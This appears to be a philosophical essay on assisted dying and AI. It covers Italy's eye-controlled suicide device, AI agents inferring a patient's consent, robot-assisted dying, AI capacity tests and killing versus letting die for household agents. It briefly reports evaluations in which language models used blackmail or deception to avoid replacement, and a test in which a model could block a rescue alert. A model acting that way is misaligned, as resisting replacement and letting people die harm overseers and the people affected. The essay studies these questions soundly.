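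*La morte arriva con un battito di ciglia* (2026), an article in the Italian bishops' daily newspaper *Avvenire*, objects to this reasoning. It complains that others had prepared the death from start to finish and left the dying person only a glance, so that people could say it was her own act.

The size of the movement can't be what matters, since pressing a button is hardly a bigger act than looking at a screen. But the writer is right that other people did almost everything else. By Lepora and Goodin's measures, the engineers' contribution was very large, because the companies had refused to build the device and Libera had no other practical way to act. The engineers therefore share responsibility for her death as helpers, but they are not her killers, since she could have left the finished device unused.

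A law can protect the choice of an assisted death and also protect people from others who try to make that choice for them. The article also asks how there can be a right to assisted suicide while encouraging suicide remains a crime, since nobody thinks it wrong to urge people to use their right to vote. The comparison is weak because a society has reasons to want everyone to vote, but no reason to want everyone who qualifies for an assisted death to choose one.

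### Why the ministry did not consider it a medical device

The Research Council asked Italy's health ministry whether the device needed approval under the European Union's rules for medical devices. The ministry said the answer depended on the purpose the developer had given the device. The rules cover products meant to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, to compensate for an injury or disability, or otherwise to protect health. This device had none of those purposes, although its software controlled a pump that was itself an approved medical product. The ministry therefore also ruled out the special exemptions for unapproved devices, which exist to benefit patients' health or public health.

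The eye control arguably did compensate for a disability, since it let Libera do what other patients do with a finger. But the ministry considered the purpose of the whole system, and on that basis its answer is hard to fault. The awkward consequence is that software whose error could kill a paralysed person falls outside the strict safety rules that may apply to software that helps her write an email.

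The ministry recommended that an accredited laboratory test the device anyway. The judge decided that Libera did not have to wait for the laboratory test, because the home test had succeeded and her suffering made further delay unacceptable. He stressed that his ruling applied only to her case. She died at home on 25 March 2026, the first person in Italy to die using an eye-controlled device, according to the news agency LaPresse.

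### Irene's decision to wait

The next known applicant, a 72-year-old woman from near Naples with the pseudonym Irene, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of Ruth's disease. She cannot move or speak and breathes through a ventilator. Her health authority approved her request in October 2025, but she was still waiting the following June. Giornale di Brescia's *Malata di Sla ha il via libera per il suicidio assistito* (2026) attributes the delay to the Tuscan health authority, which wanted to retest the device before handing it over.

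In August 2026 a court in Torre Annunziata ordered the Tuscan authority to lend the assisted-suicide device. Irene had confirmed her wish to the judge by video link, using an eye pointer, according to Luna (2026), in *Fine vita, donna con Sla ottiene il dispositivo per il suicidio assistito*. She already used the pointer for everyday communication and would also use it to control the device. A fault in reading her eyes could therefore affect both her testimony and her last act. Her family and doctors have long talked with her through the pointer, so they are more likely to notice such a fault.

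Irene tried the device on 14 September and then decided to wait. InterNapoli's *Fine vita, l'Asl dovrà garantire lo strumento per il suicidio assistito* quotes her as saying that she was reassured to find she could manage the procedure. She still wanted an assisted death, but she also wanted more time with her husband and daughter, and did not want to choose a date merely because the machine might no longer be available. In October the court ordered a copy of the device for the Naples authority, so that the original could go to other patients.

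Her decision supports the claim by Libera's lawyers that people die too early for fear of losing the chance. It also shows that Velleman's cashier, who is better off without the key to the safe, is not a good model for every patient. Irene seems to find life easier to bear now that she can end it. One case can't show how common this is, and someone with a less devoted family might feel pressured by the same offer.

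By early December 2026 an accredited laboratory had certified the device, now called AICO. Pisanews' *Fine vita, l’Asl Toscana nord ovest certifica il dispositivo a controllo oculare* (2026) reports that the Tuscan authority then lent it, by its own account without a court order, to an authority in another region. NoiTV's *Fine vita anche per le persone immobilizzate* (2026) mentions another case in Campania, the region around Naples, in which the device was in use after certification.

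Cardinal Paolo Lojudice, who heads the Tuscan bishops' conference, said he was worried that patients no longer needed to go to a judge. In NoiTV's *Lojudice contro il macchinario per il suicidio assistito per gli immobilizzati* (2026), he calls for better palliative care and more support for patients who are lonely or in pain. That call is reasonable whatever one thinks of the device, but he may overestimate how much the judges safeguarded patients. They mainly made reluctant authorities supply equipment to patients whom doctors had already approved, and the health service still has to check that the conditions are met.

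### Acting on a patient's signal

Swiss law makes killing on request a crime, but punishes assisting a suicide only if the helper has selfish motives. The Swiss doctor Daphné Berner had a patient with ALS who was too paralysed to carry out the last step herself. They agreed on a signal, and when the patient moved her foot, Berner opened the infusion, which is what Libera had first asked her own doctor to do.

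A court in Boudry acquitted Berner in 2010. According to a press report quoted in *Dying with dignity or the death of dignity* (Loup, 2020), the court found no doubt about the patient's consent and held that a homicide can be excusable when it is necessary to end a "martyrdom". The court excused Berner for killing the patient, and apparently did not argue that the patient had performed the last act through her. The Italian courts avoided the need for such an excuse by ensuring that Libera could perform the last act herself.

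If Berner's patient could move her foot to give a signal, she could perhaps have operated a control with it. That movement would then have been the last act, and Berner would have been only a helper. Loup similarly observes that with a suitable device, the Berner case need never have arisen. The trials of Jack Kevorkian, the American doctor who built devices for patients to operate themselves, show how much can depend on who performs the last act. Juries acquitted him in three trials over assisted suicides. In 1998 he performed the last act himself for Thomas Youk, who was severely disabled by ALS, and a jury convicted him of murder.

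Much depends on where the signal goes, because after the patient gave it, Berner still had to decide whether to act. She could have looked at the patient's face and asked once more. She could also have refused, or mistaken a spasm for the signal. A human helper is both a safeguard and a source of error, and she is responsible for what she does at that point. McMahan's suggestion that a helper might exercise the patient's agency for him fits Berner about as well as it could fit anyone, because she acted only when the patient told her to, but she could not hand over her own ability to refuse.

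### A doctor, a fixed mechanism and an AI

Suppose Ruth can now move only her eyes, and she looks at the word "yes" on a screen. If a doctor sees this and performs the last act, the doctor has made a decision of her own. If the glance starts a fixed mechanism, nobody decides anything after it, because the mechanism responds as its makers decided long before, when they did not know whether Ruth would ever use it. An AI that interprets her glance differs from both, whether or not an AI can be a moral agent, because the same glance can have different results depending on what else the program has taken into account.

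Imagine that the glance is ambiguous. It is twice as likely if Ruth means "start" as if she is merely looking around. The agent has also read seven months of her letters, from which it estimates a 95 per cent chance that she wants to die tonight. By Bayes' rule, the glance raises its estimate to about 97.4 per cent:

(0.95 × 2) / (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.974

An agent that starts the procedure whenever its estimate exceeds 97 per cent would now start it. If another patient's letters had given an estimate of only 50 per cent, the same glance would raise it to 67 per cent, and the agent would not start. Ruth would die and the other patient would not, mostly because of letters Ruth wrote months ago.

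Such an agent might well be more accurate than a simple switch. But the more it relies on what it already believes about Ruth, the less her death depends on what she does at the end, and the closer the agent comes to acting without her permission on a wish it has inferred. So it is misleading to call the glance Ruth's last act merely because it came last.

A developer could avoid much of this by letting the agent use background information only to stop the procedure. If Ruth wrote to her daughter that morning about a visit next week, the agent could pause and alert her doctor. But it could not proceed without a clear confirmation, however many letters in favour of dying it found. The rule would sometimes frustrate a patient who really wanted to go ahead, but the decision to start would remain hers.

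It also matters whether the signal's meaning was fixed in advance. Berner and her patient had agreed what a movement of the foot would mean, and Libera knew what each confirmation would do. With a fixed code like this, the patient decides what she is authorising when she uses it. Ruth might instead say to her household agent, "I can't do this any more. Finish it," which could refer to her life or to the tax form on the screen. If the agent has to work out which she meant, it decides after the fact what her words authorised.

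What Libera's device does matters more than *Avvenire*'s description of it as an intelligent machine. Eye-tracking software may use machine learning to estimate where she is looking and still leave the choice to her. An agent that estimates what she wants makes part of the choice for her, even if its program is simpler.

### Robots that help patients die

Tonkens (2015), in *Ethics of robotic assisted dying*, argues that if physician-assisted suicide is permissible, and if hospitals and homes use robots as caregivers, then it is permissible for those robots to help eligible patients die at their sound request. He finds no moral problem in this beyond those that care robots and physician-assisted suicide already have. Laws usually let doctors refuse, so a patient who meets every legal condition may still find nobody to help. Tonkens sees a major benefit in using robots because they would always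 help those who were genuinely eligible.

This would help patients in remote places, or in hospitals where every doctor objects. But a robot that always helps is only a benefit if it can identify who is eligible. When several doctors refuse a patient, some may be imposing their own moral views, while others may have noticed signs of pressure, such as the patient's son answering all the questions. A robot that cannot refuse for bad reasons may also be unable to refuse for good reasons that nobody programmed into it.

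Even if robot care and robot help in dying are each acceptable, giving both jobs to one robot can create a new problem. A patient may depend on her care robot for food, washing and company. If the same robot can help her die, she may begin to see every delay in her care as a hint that she should ask to die. A human nurse could create the same fear, which is one reason many people want to keep assisted dying apart from ordinary care. Hospitals could reduce the problem by using a separate machine that enters the patient's room only after she has asked for it and independent doctors have approved.

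Battisti (2025), in *AI-Assisted Suicide*, goes further than Tonkens. He argues that when an AI delivers the drug at a patient's request, the death belongs in a separate category from the established forms of assisted dying because of who bears moral and legal responsibility. He then judges the practice by the main arguments for preferring assisted suicide to euthanasia, and by those for the reverse, and finds it better by both standards. He concludes that it should replace the existing methods wherever feasible.

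People who prefer assisted suicide to euthanasia usually do so because the patient keeps control and no one has to kill her. Those who prefer euthanasia point out that it is open to patients who can't act for themselves and that less can go wrong. A machine that acts reliably on a patient's command might offer all these advantages and spare doctors an act that some find deeply distressing.

The new category nevertheless seems to combine two practices that are better kept separate. In Libera's case a machine delivered the drug, but she performed the last act, so her death was an assisted suicide in the ordinary sense. If an AI chose the moment or judged whether a vague remark was a command, the patient would no longer perform the last act, and her death would resemble euthanasia except that no human had carried it out. Calling both "AI-assisted suicide" would hide whether the patient performs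 the last act herself, which is the difference that matters most to someone who might change her mind.

Even if no human kills the patient, somebody trained the system, set its threshold and installed it in the patient's room. If it acts on a misunderstood remark, those people can't all defend themselves by blaming the machine. A doctor who performs euthanasia at least knows that she will have to account for it. Replacing her with a machine might relieve doctors of responsibility mainly by making it harder to identify anyone who is responsible.

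Some patients would also lose out if a machine replaced the doctor. Many of those who can choose who performs the last act, as patients in Canada can, may want it to be a person they trust. If respect for the patient's choice is the reason for offering a machine, it is also a reason to let her choose a doctor.

### A test that decides who may use the machine

A medical commission and an ethics committee had already assessed whether Libera should have access to an assisted death, and her device's software only checked that she was operating the pump deliberately. Philip Nitschke, the founder of the right-to-die group Exit International, wants software to do the assessment too. He designed the Sarco, a capsule that the user operates from inside, and has proposed replacing the usual psychiatric assessment of mental capacity with an AI test. Anyone who passed would gain access to the capsule,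 so one system would both decide who may die and carry out the death.

The AI test has not yet determined whether anyone lives or dies. It played no part in the first death in a Sarco, that of a 64-year-old American woman in Switzerland in September 2024. According to the organisation that arranged her death, a psychiatrist had assessed her. On the day she died, Switzerland's interior minister told parliament that the capsule did not comply with product safety law, and the police detained several people.

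Nitschke wants the test because he believes a competent adult should not need a doctor's permission to die. The test has some merit. Psychiatrists differ in how they assess patients, and some may conclude that a person lacks capacity because they disapprove of the decision to die. A published test would at least ask everyone the same questions, and researchers could check its results.

But a test of capacity must assess more than knowledge of the facts. Under English law, for example, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A program can check understanding with a few questions. Weighing is harder to check, because a severely depressed person may describe every alternative correctly and give none of them any weight. An online test may also fail to reveal that a relative is sitting beside the applicant, or that another AI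 is supplying the answers.

Even an accurate test of capacity could do much worse once it replaced the doctors. Suppose it gives the right answer for 95 per cent of people who have capacity and 95 per cent of people who don't. Doctors currently send 1,000 applicants to take it, of whom 900 have capacity. It passes 855 of those and 5 of the other 100, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people who pass lack capacity. Now suppose anyone can apply directly, and half of the next 1,000 applicants are in a crisis that has taken away their capacity. The test is as accurate as before, but it passes 475 people who have capacity and 25 who do not, so 1 in 20 of those with access to the capsule should not have it.

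Suicidal intent can also change within hours, so a test passed at noon may not reflect the person's state of mind when they enter the capsule that night. Repeating the test would help with this, but would not correct a mistake the program makes about the same person every time. A second psychiatrist, by contrast, can disagree with the first for reasons the first had not considered.

The test would also wrongly reject 45 of the 900 competent people in the first group. Someone like Ruth could ask a psychiatrist why he had doubted her capacity, answer his concerns and seek another opinion. If the program gave her only a score, she would not know what concerns to answer.

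## Whether the distinction applies to an AI's conduct

Ruth's agent may not be a moral agent, meaning someone who can have duties and deserve blame. It also has no body or plans that a duty to rescue people could disrupt. So even when it clearly lets someone die rather than killing them, this may not excuse it as it would excuse a neighbour.

Woollard examines this problem for driverless cars in *The New Trolley Problem*. She asks two questions that don't arise for a human driver: what moral difference it makes that a machine does harm instead of merely allowing it, and what difference it makes that a human designed it to do so. The second question is part of the first, which also concerns owners, users and regulators. She thinks the answers depend on how people think of the machine's behaviour, what kinds of machine they build, and what they expect of its makers and owners. Much of this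 is unsettled, and she suspects that people will partly have to negotiate new distinctions.

### Two journeys to hospital

She does think some answers are wrong. In one of her cases, a driver is taking a passenger to hospital by trolley when he sees someone stuck on the track. If he stops, the passenger will die of her injuries, and if he goes on, the trolley will kill the person on the track. In the other case, a driverless car is carrying the passenger down a road too narrow to swerve on, and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it.

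Woollard holds that the trolley and the car must both stop. The best explanation of why the trolley must stop is that going on would be doing harm, and the person on the track is morally protected against that. The simplest explanation for the car is the same, so she rejects the view that constraints on doing harm don't apply to machines at all.

One person dies whatever the car does, so a car programmed only to minimize deaths would have no reason to prefer either action. A consequentialist can reply that people would be afraid to walk near cars that ran over pedestrians to save time, and that a rule requiring cars to stop is better for everyone in the long run. That gives a regulator a good reason to impose the rule, but it doesn't explain why the pedestrian himself would have a complaint if the car broke it.

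Daniel's gate could raise the same problem. Suppose he has fallen behind it, and an ambulance carrying his neighbour can get out in time only if the agent swings the gate open across him. If Woollard is right about the car, the agent must leave the gate shut, even though the neighbour will die.

### How researchers label what language models do

Researchers who test language models already use the vocabulary of killing and letting die, though not always consistently. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which a model can stop an emergency alert by submitting an override code, so that nobody rescues a person in danger. The paper calls its grading prompt a "murder judge", but the question in the prompt is whether the model chose to let the person die.

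Submitting the code resembles switching off Daniel's alarm. It is killing on Quinn's account and letting die on Foot's. On Woollard's, the answer depends on whether the alert was there for the victim's use, which it presumably was. The grading is based on the model's intention instead of this distinction, so a model that submits the code because it believes the code will send help doesn't count as harmful. This is sensible in a test for malice, but the test can't show whether a model treats blocking a rescue as worse than failing to start one.

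*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent changes what would otherwise happen from whether a given event takes place. The difference matters for software because a standing order can go through when the agent does nothing.

A third distinction appears in a version of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Claude must weigh, among other things, whether it would cause a harm directly or help a human who then causes it, although being a distant cause isn't good either, according to the same text. This is closer to the distinction between killing and assisting than to the one between killing and letting die. The rationale is presumably that the other person's free decision comes between the help and the harm, which is true whether a human or a program gave the help.

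### Whether a machine can wrong anyone

It isn't obvious that constraints on doing harm cover machines. Woollard illustrates this in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* with the example of lightning, which doesn't violate a man's rights when it strikes him. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves place autonomous machines nearer to natural disasters than to people. They argue that an agent must act intentionally and therefore for a reason, that this requires something like a belief or desire, and that beliefs and desires require consciousness. They conclude that machines aren't agents because they lack consciousness, at least for now.

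If this is correct, nothing a machine does can be wrong, and only its results can be good or bad. The best world would be one in which machines produced the best results they could. But Talbot, Jenkins and Purves don't conclude that people should build such machines. Someone who builds a machine that will kill Agatha seems to do no less wrong than someone who kills her himself.

Christian List rejects their argument. He thinks a machine can have beliefs and desires in the same sense as a company, even though neither has conscious experience, and that engineers could in principle build morally responsible machines. Floridi and Sanders require much less for moral agency. They count anything as a moral agent if its actions have results that people care about, which includes a program that handles email. They call such a program accountable but not responsible.

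*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scale by James Moor that helps to place these views. It runs from machines that merely have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys, through safe autopilots and programs that calculate with ethical quantities, to full agents that can make moral judgments and justify them. A language model can write a justification for almost anything it does, but Talbot, Jenkins and Purves would say that it holds none of the beliefs it expresses, and List would ask how well those expressions fit the rest of its conduct.

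The dispute seems to put Daniel's rights in doubt, because a right normally corresponds to somebody's duty. If the agent has no duties, it can't have breached one by crushing him with the gate, and his death starts to look like bad luck. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. McMahan replied that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is not subject to moral constraints and so can't violate a right.

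Woollard suggests that people can extend the protection by convention. They already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver, and they could treat a driverless car as an extension of some person or even as an agent in its own right. Because people decide what machines do, a right against machines avoids the problems of a right against trees and rain clouds, which would either be pointless or oblige everyone to shield everyone else from the weather.

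The convention may matter little for a household agent. Somebody chose to connect a language model to Daniel's gate, and Daniel's claim not to be crushed holds against that person and the company that sold it, whatever kind of thing the program is. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm 2017) approaches the matter through collaboration between humans and machines. In later work that Woollard discusses, Nyholm suggests that if people can adjust a machine and switch it off, they should think of it as a supervised member of a team and hold the humans in charge responsible. This fits an agent whose owner checks what it is doing, but it fits less well if the agent works unsupervised for days or is checked only by another copy of the same program.

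### Reasons about the victim and reasons about the one who acts

Philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm justify it in different ways. Foot and Quinn base it on the victim, who they argue has a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. Samuel Scheffler bases it on the person who acts, and Woollard bases it on both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons based on that status arguably apply to both. On her view, reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. This seems right, and it means we can apply the constraint on killing to machines without first having a theory of machine agency, because Daniel's body is his own whether a burglar or a program closes the gate on it.

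Scheffler's argument is harder to apply to an AI agent. He argues that people who accept a moral requirement see themselves as responsible for regulating their own conduct, so they already attach special importance to what they do. A morality that treated their conduct as just another means to good outcomes would undermine that attitude. It would also rule out blame that a person deserves whether or not blaming them does any good. An AI agent may check its plans against its instructions, but if it can't deserve blame, only part of this argument applies to it. The argument still applies to the people who build the agent.

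Some reasons for the distinction concern personal integrity. A nurse may refuse to kill a patient partly because she doesn't want to be someone who has killed. This kind of reason is controversial even for humans, and Persson sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a set of deontological principles written for language models, one of which gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it. That principle can be justified by what victims are owed. But the set also permits agents to pursue personal ends when something else would do more good, and it refers to keeping one's own moral agency untainted. Daniel's agent has no obvious personal ends, and an agent that put its own clean record first might leave him on the floor.

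Basing the constraint against killing only on the one who acts would be dangerous. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. If it were wrong only because of what it would make of the pusher, a robot could permissibly push him, and anyone who wanted a forbidden killing done could use a robot to do it. The stranger's own claim not to be killed must therefore be at least part of the reason not to push him.

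If Foot is right, a sincere request like Ruth's removes the objection based on the victim's right to life. If Kamm is right, some of the objections based on the killer's point of view may not apply to a machine. So the difference between killing and letting die may matter least when the request is valid and the helper is a program. The remaining objections concern the risk of mistakes, the effects on other people and the difficulty of holding anyone to account. These can be very strong, but they don't depend on killing being worse in itself than letting die.

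Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser add that it is morally problematic to give robots decisions that require moral judgment, because robots can't act for the right reasons. Ruth might well want whoever ends her life to understand what they are doing. But deciding not to call an ambulance also requires moral judgment, so the objection, if it succeeds, is a reason not to leave either decision to a program.

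### An agent with no life of its own

The reasons that concern the one who acts suggest an argument for giving AI agents less freedom to stay passive:

1. People have a permission to let others die because they need protection from demands that would take over their bodies and lives.
2. An AI agent has no body or life that such demands could take over.
3. So this permission does not extend to an AI agent.
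4. Therefore, unless there is some other reason for it to stay passive, an AI agent that can prevent a death should do so.

The first premise leaves out another reason for letting people die, which is that they have refused help. If Ruth refused her ventilator, her doctor would have to turn it off because she has authority over her own body, not because keeping her alive would be too much trouble. That authority is the same whether the helper is a doctor, a daughter or a program, so the argument gives her agent no duty to stop her. It does apply to Daniel, who wants to live, and to the nineteen-year-old in crisis, whose refusal of help lacks the authority of Ruth's.

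Woollard comes close to this argument in discussing a case by Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an empty driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into him. Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard sets aside whether the car may kill the motorcyclist and asks who would find the requirement too demanding, since nobody is in the car. List thinks that if machines have rights at all, they have them in the way a university does, for the sake of beings who matter in themselves. It is unclear how letting an empty car stay out of a rescue would serve those beings.

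Programmers might say that the demand falls on them. But they have to make the car respond to the situation somehow, and Woollard points out that programming it to act takes no more agency on their part than programming it not to. The owner might lose a car, but people have a much weaker permission to withhold their property from a rescue than to withhold their bodies. She concludes that if the law were clear and the engineering feasible, society could reasonably require driverless cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of being allowed on the road.

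*Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* discusses tests in which language models used blackmail or deception when they faced replacement, and calls this "ostensible agency". This behaviour does not necessarily count against the second premise, because a program that acts to avoid replacement may still have no life that can go well or badly. Some philosophers suggest that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent even though nothing could harm it in a way that matters morally. It would then have duties to others without having claims of its own.

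In most household cases the conclusion would hold even if the second premise were false. Calling a nurse for Daniel takes his agent a moment and doesn't keep it from doing anything else. Even a human with a life of her own would have no excuse for not saving him if she only had to press a button beside her hand.

### Reasons for an agent to hold back

Privacy is the most important of the other reasons. A neighbour can prevent few deaths because she knows little about what goes on next door. An agent that reads a person's letters and can listen through household devices could prevent many more, but only by watching constantly for signs of danger.

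Woollard discusses driverless cars with passengers. Suppose such a car could stop a crash by putting itself in the way. Nobody would be asking the passengers to do anything, but the rescue would put them at risk because they would move with the car. In such cases, the permission to stay out of a rescue protects the people inside the machine. Ruth is in a similar position. Her agent holds her letters and accounts and controls the lock on her front door, so a rescue that uses the agent also uses her private life.

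This privacy protection belongs to the user, who can waive it. If Daniel has asked the agent to watch his breathing and call for help, the agent can't cite his privacy as a reason for not calling. Privacy is also a stronger reason for an agent not to search for signs of danger than for it not to respond to what a person has just told it.

Another reason is the number of false alerts an agent would send at scale. Suppose a million people use an agent, and in one week 1,000 of them are in danger of suicide. The agent recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would send 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. About eleven out of every twelve alerts would be wrong, and some would send strangers to the home of someone who had only quoted a song.

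People would also learn how the agent behaves. Few others will hear of it if a friend breaks a confidence once, but if an agent is known to alert the police, people in crisis may stop confiding in any copy of it. The agent would then lose the chance to suggest that they call someone. Anthropic makes a related point in its constitution for Claude, which gives the company's specific guidelines priority over general helpfulness partly because the company can see patterns that individual conversations may not reveal.

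An agent may also lack the authority to intervene. Ruth's agent, for example, is not her guardian. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous, let alone challenge the decision. They would let robots hand some decisions to a human, and they think a competent adult's risky choices may fall outside a robot's responsibility. Lack of authority is a strong reason not to lock Ruth's door or cancel her appointments, but a weaker reason not to tell a nurse that someone has collapsed, because the nurse can then decide what to do.

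Finally, intervening is costly for the people who run the agent. If each of those 10,890 alerts took a member of staff twenty minutes, the company would need about ninety full-time staff. Woollard accepts that a requirement to intervene can demand too much of programmers, owners or users, for example if they might be held liable for an intervention whose legality is disputed. But for a company with a million customers, the cost of ninety salaries isn't comparable to the loss of a human life, or to having one's own life taken over by the needs of others. A regulator could require the company to pay that cost as a condition of selling the product.

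These reasons are all about protecting people, not the agent, so they apply only where those people would suffer. If Daniel has agreed to monitoring, the readings are reliable and a nurse is on call, the agent has no justification for ignoring his collapse. The case of the nineteen-year-old is much harder. He is in more danger than Ruth if the agent does nothing, but he may never have agreed to monitoring, and the agent may not be able to tell him apart from Ruth.

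### What falls within a machine's responsibility

Designers could avoid an unlimited duty to rescue by deciding in advance which harms a machine should prevent. Hutler and colleagues call this the machine's "sphere of responsibility", which depends on its task, abilities and surroundings. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive that someone has fallen there. Responsibility in this sense concerns only what the machine should be built to avoid, not whether it is to blame.

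Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Hutler and colleagues think this law blurs the difference between not harming and helping. Yet they also count some inaction as causing harm. They say a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from a patient causes the infection that follows, because it has left its task unfinished.

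On that view, Daniel's agent causes his death when it doesn't book the nurse, since booking her is its job. Foot, Quinn and Woollard would say it lets him die. Their answer seems better. A lifeguard who reads a novel while a swimmer drowns lets him drown, and her job explains why this is much worse than when a sunbather does the same. But Hutler and colleagues are right about what matters for design. People who rely on a machine for a task stop making other arrangements, so its failure can be as deadly as an attack.

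They also propose a "Partnership Principle", under which people may use a robot for a task only if they reasonably believe it will respect the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. A doctor in Leeds who isn't allowed to arrange a patient's journey to a clinic abroad can't leave it to the surgery's AI agent, and a nurse on night duty can't leave a program that ignores alarms to watch her patients. They allow exceptions where little is at stake, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into someone's toe.

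The principle's implications are less clear when Ruth herself uses the agent. She breaks no law and may breach no duty by ending her own life, so she isn't evading an obligation by asking a machine to help. But if the company that runs the agent could not lawfully help her through an employee, the principle suggests that it should not do so through a program.

### Whether the machine's omission is its maker's act

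Suppose Daniel collapses and dies. His agent called nobody, because its developer had written a rule against calling the emergency services. The agent only let him die, but the developer may seem to have killed him, because writing the rule was an action.

That conclusion is too quick. If a woman signs a statement every morning that she will rescue nobody that day, and then walks past a drowning man, she lets him die, even though signing was an action. The developer's rule is connected to Daniel's death only through a call that nobody made. On Woollard's analysis, such an absence normally breaks the chain between someone's conduct and a death.

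Whether the developer acted or overlooked something is a different matter from whether the agent did harm or allowed it, as four versions of Daniel's death show:

| | The agent does harm | The agent allows harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wrote a rule | It switches off Daniel's own alarm to save power, as the rule requires | It doesn't call for help, because the rule forbids it |
| The developer never considered the case | It closes the gate on him, because nobody planned for a person in the gateway | It goes on sorting his mail, because nobody planned for a collapse |

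In the gate case the developer's mistake was an omission, but the developer also built and sold the system that crushed Daniel, so it is much closer to having killed him than a developer whose rule kept the agent from calling for help. It is harder to say which row a case belongs in when the agent is a language model, because developers train most of its behaviour from examples instead of writing it as rules. An agent may fail to call for help because it learned to be cautious from thousands of unrelated examples.

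A company may want its agent to stay passive for self-interested reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. This motive makes the company's conduct worse but does not turn it into killing. Quinn's train example might suggest another way to hold the developer responsible for killing, since the rescuer in it also lets the train run on for his own purposes. But the cases differ because the train hits its victim, whereas the passive agent touches nobody.

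The developer can come closer to killing Daniel in other ways. If earlier versions of the agent called for help and an update removed the feature, the developer has removed a barrier between him and death. Barry and Øverland would call this enabling, and if the feature was part of what Daniel had bought, Woollard could count it as doing harm. If the developer advertised that the agent would call for help, and Daniel therefore gave up the alarm he used to wear round his neck, the developer can't defend itself by saying that it merely failed to rescue him.

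Even without an update or a promise, a developer has less excuse than a bystander for not helping. A bystander would have to interrupt her life to help, whereas a developer has to decide how its agent will respond anyway, and making the agent call for help usually takes little more work than making it do nothing. So a developer that designs an agent to let Daniel die is itself letting him die, but it can't claim much of the permission that usually makes letting die easier to justify.

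A developer's responsibility also continues after release. Suppose a company learns that its agent has been switching off alarms in customers' homes, and it could fix the fault tonight. If it waits, it is like the woman who poisoned the teapot in the morning and says nothing in the afternoon. Charlotte Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that such cases are common in real life and belong to a larger group in which someone contributes to a harm in more than one way. One example is people deciding whether to limit the effects of their own past emissions. The company has a stronger duty to fix its own agent than to fix a rival's equally dangerous one.

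Developers also make their decisions before anyone knows who will be harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unruh has argued elsewhere that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the conduct raises somebody's risk in advance. Suppose that 1,000 of a million elderly people die each year because nobody finds them after a fall. With a household agent, only 200 die this way, but the gates and doors it controls kill another 20. If a company sells the agent and the benefits and dangers are evenly spread, everyone's risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500. The company could then justify its decision even to the people the gates might kill, though it would still have to compensate the families of those killed and make the gates safer.

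The same justification would not work for an agent that helps people die. People prone to suicidal crises would face a higher risk of dying during one, while most of the benefit would go to people like Ruth. The developer may not know the names of those at risk, but it knows before it releases the agent that they will be among its users.

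## Refusing, staying passive and intervening

A developer that doesn't want its agent to help people die still has to decide what the agent does when someone asks. Suppose Ruth asks the agent on Monday to send her application to the clinic, which must receive it by Friday. If the agent refuses, it tells her that it won't send the form, and she has four days to ask her daughter to do it. If it stays passive, it keeps sorting her mail without sending the form or telling her that it won't, and she learns on Saturday that the deadline has passed. If it intervenes, it might warn the clinic that she is unwell or send an ambulance to her home.

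An agent that refuses or stays passive removes one way for a person to get an assisted death. An agent that intervenes goes further, because it obstructs plans that never depended on it or tells others what the person said in private.

Passivity is sometimes the most respectful response. If Ruth books the appointment herself and the agent only sees it in her calendar, leaving it alone lets her carry out her own decision. Passivity becomes a problem when she has asked the agent to do something and assumes from its silence that it is doing it.

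### Why an agent that refuses need not intervene

Most reasons for an agent to refuse to help Ruth are not also reasons to stop her. A company may not want its product to take part in any death, and the product takes no part if it declines. The law may forbid assistance, as it does in the UK, and still leave a competent adult free to end her own life. A developer may fear that offers of assisted death put pressure on ill people in general, but calling an ambulance for Ruth would not relieve that pressure.

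Concern for the person's welfare, by contrast, can be a reason to intervene as well as to refuse. If the agent refuses to help the nineteen-year-old because his death would be a terrible loss to him, that loss is also a reason to alert somebody. The same would be true of Ruth if she were wrong about her own good. But her authority over her own life counts against stopping her, while the agent can refuse to help without overriding that authority.

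Doubt about who is asking also supports refusal more strongly than it supports intervention. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, the death of someone in a passing crisis is a loss of 1,000, the delay that a refusal causes someone like Ruth is a loss of 5, and an unwanted alert is a further loss of 50 to her. Suppose also that everyone in crisis would die if the agent helped, 4 in 100 would die if it refused, and 2 in 100 would die if it refused and sent an alert. Refusing is then better than helping if the chance that the person is in crisis is above about 0.5 per cent. Adding an alert is better than refusing alone only if that chance is above about 71 per cent.

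The gap is so wide because refusal has already prevented most of the deaths, so an alert can prevent fewer. It narrows when the danger is immediate. If half of those refused would die that night and an alert would save half of them, the threshold for an alert falls from 71 per cent to about 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an agent can reasonably refuse a thousand people and alert someone about only a few of them.

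### Conscientious objection with and without referral

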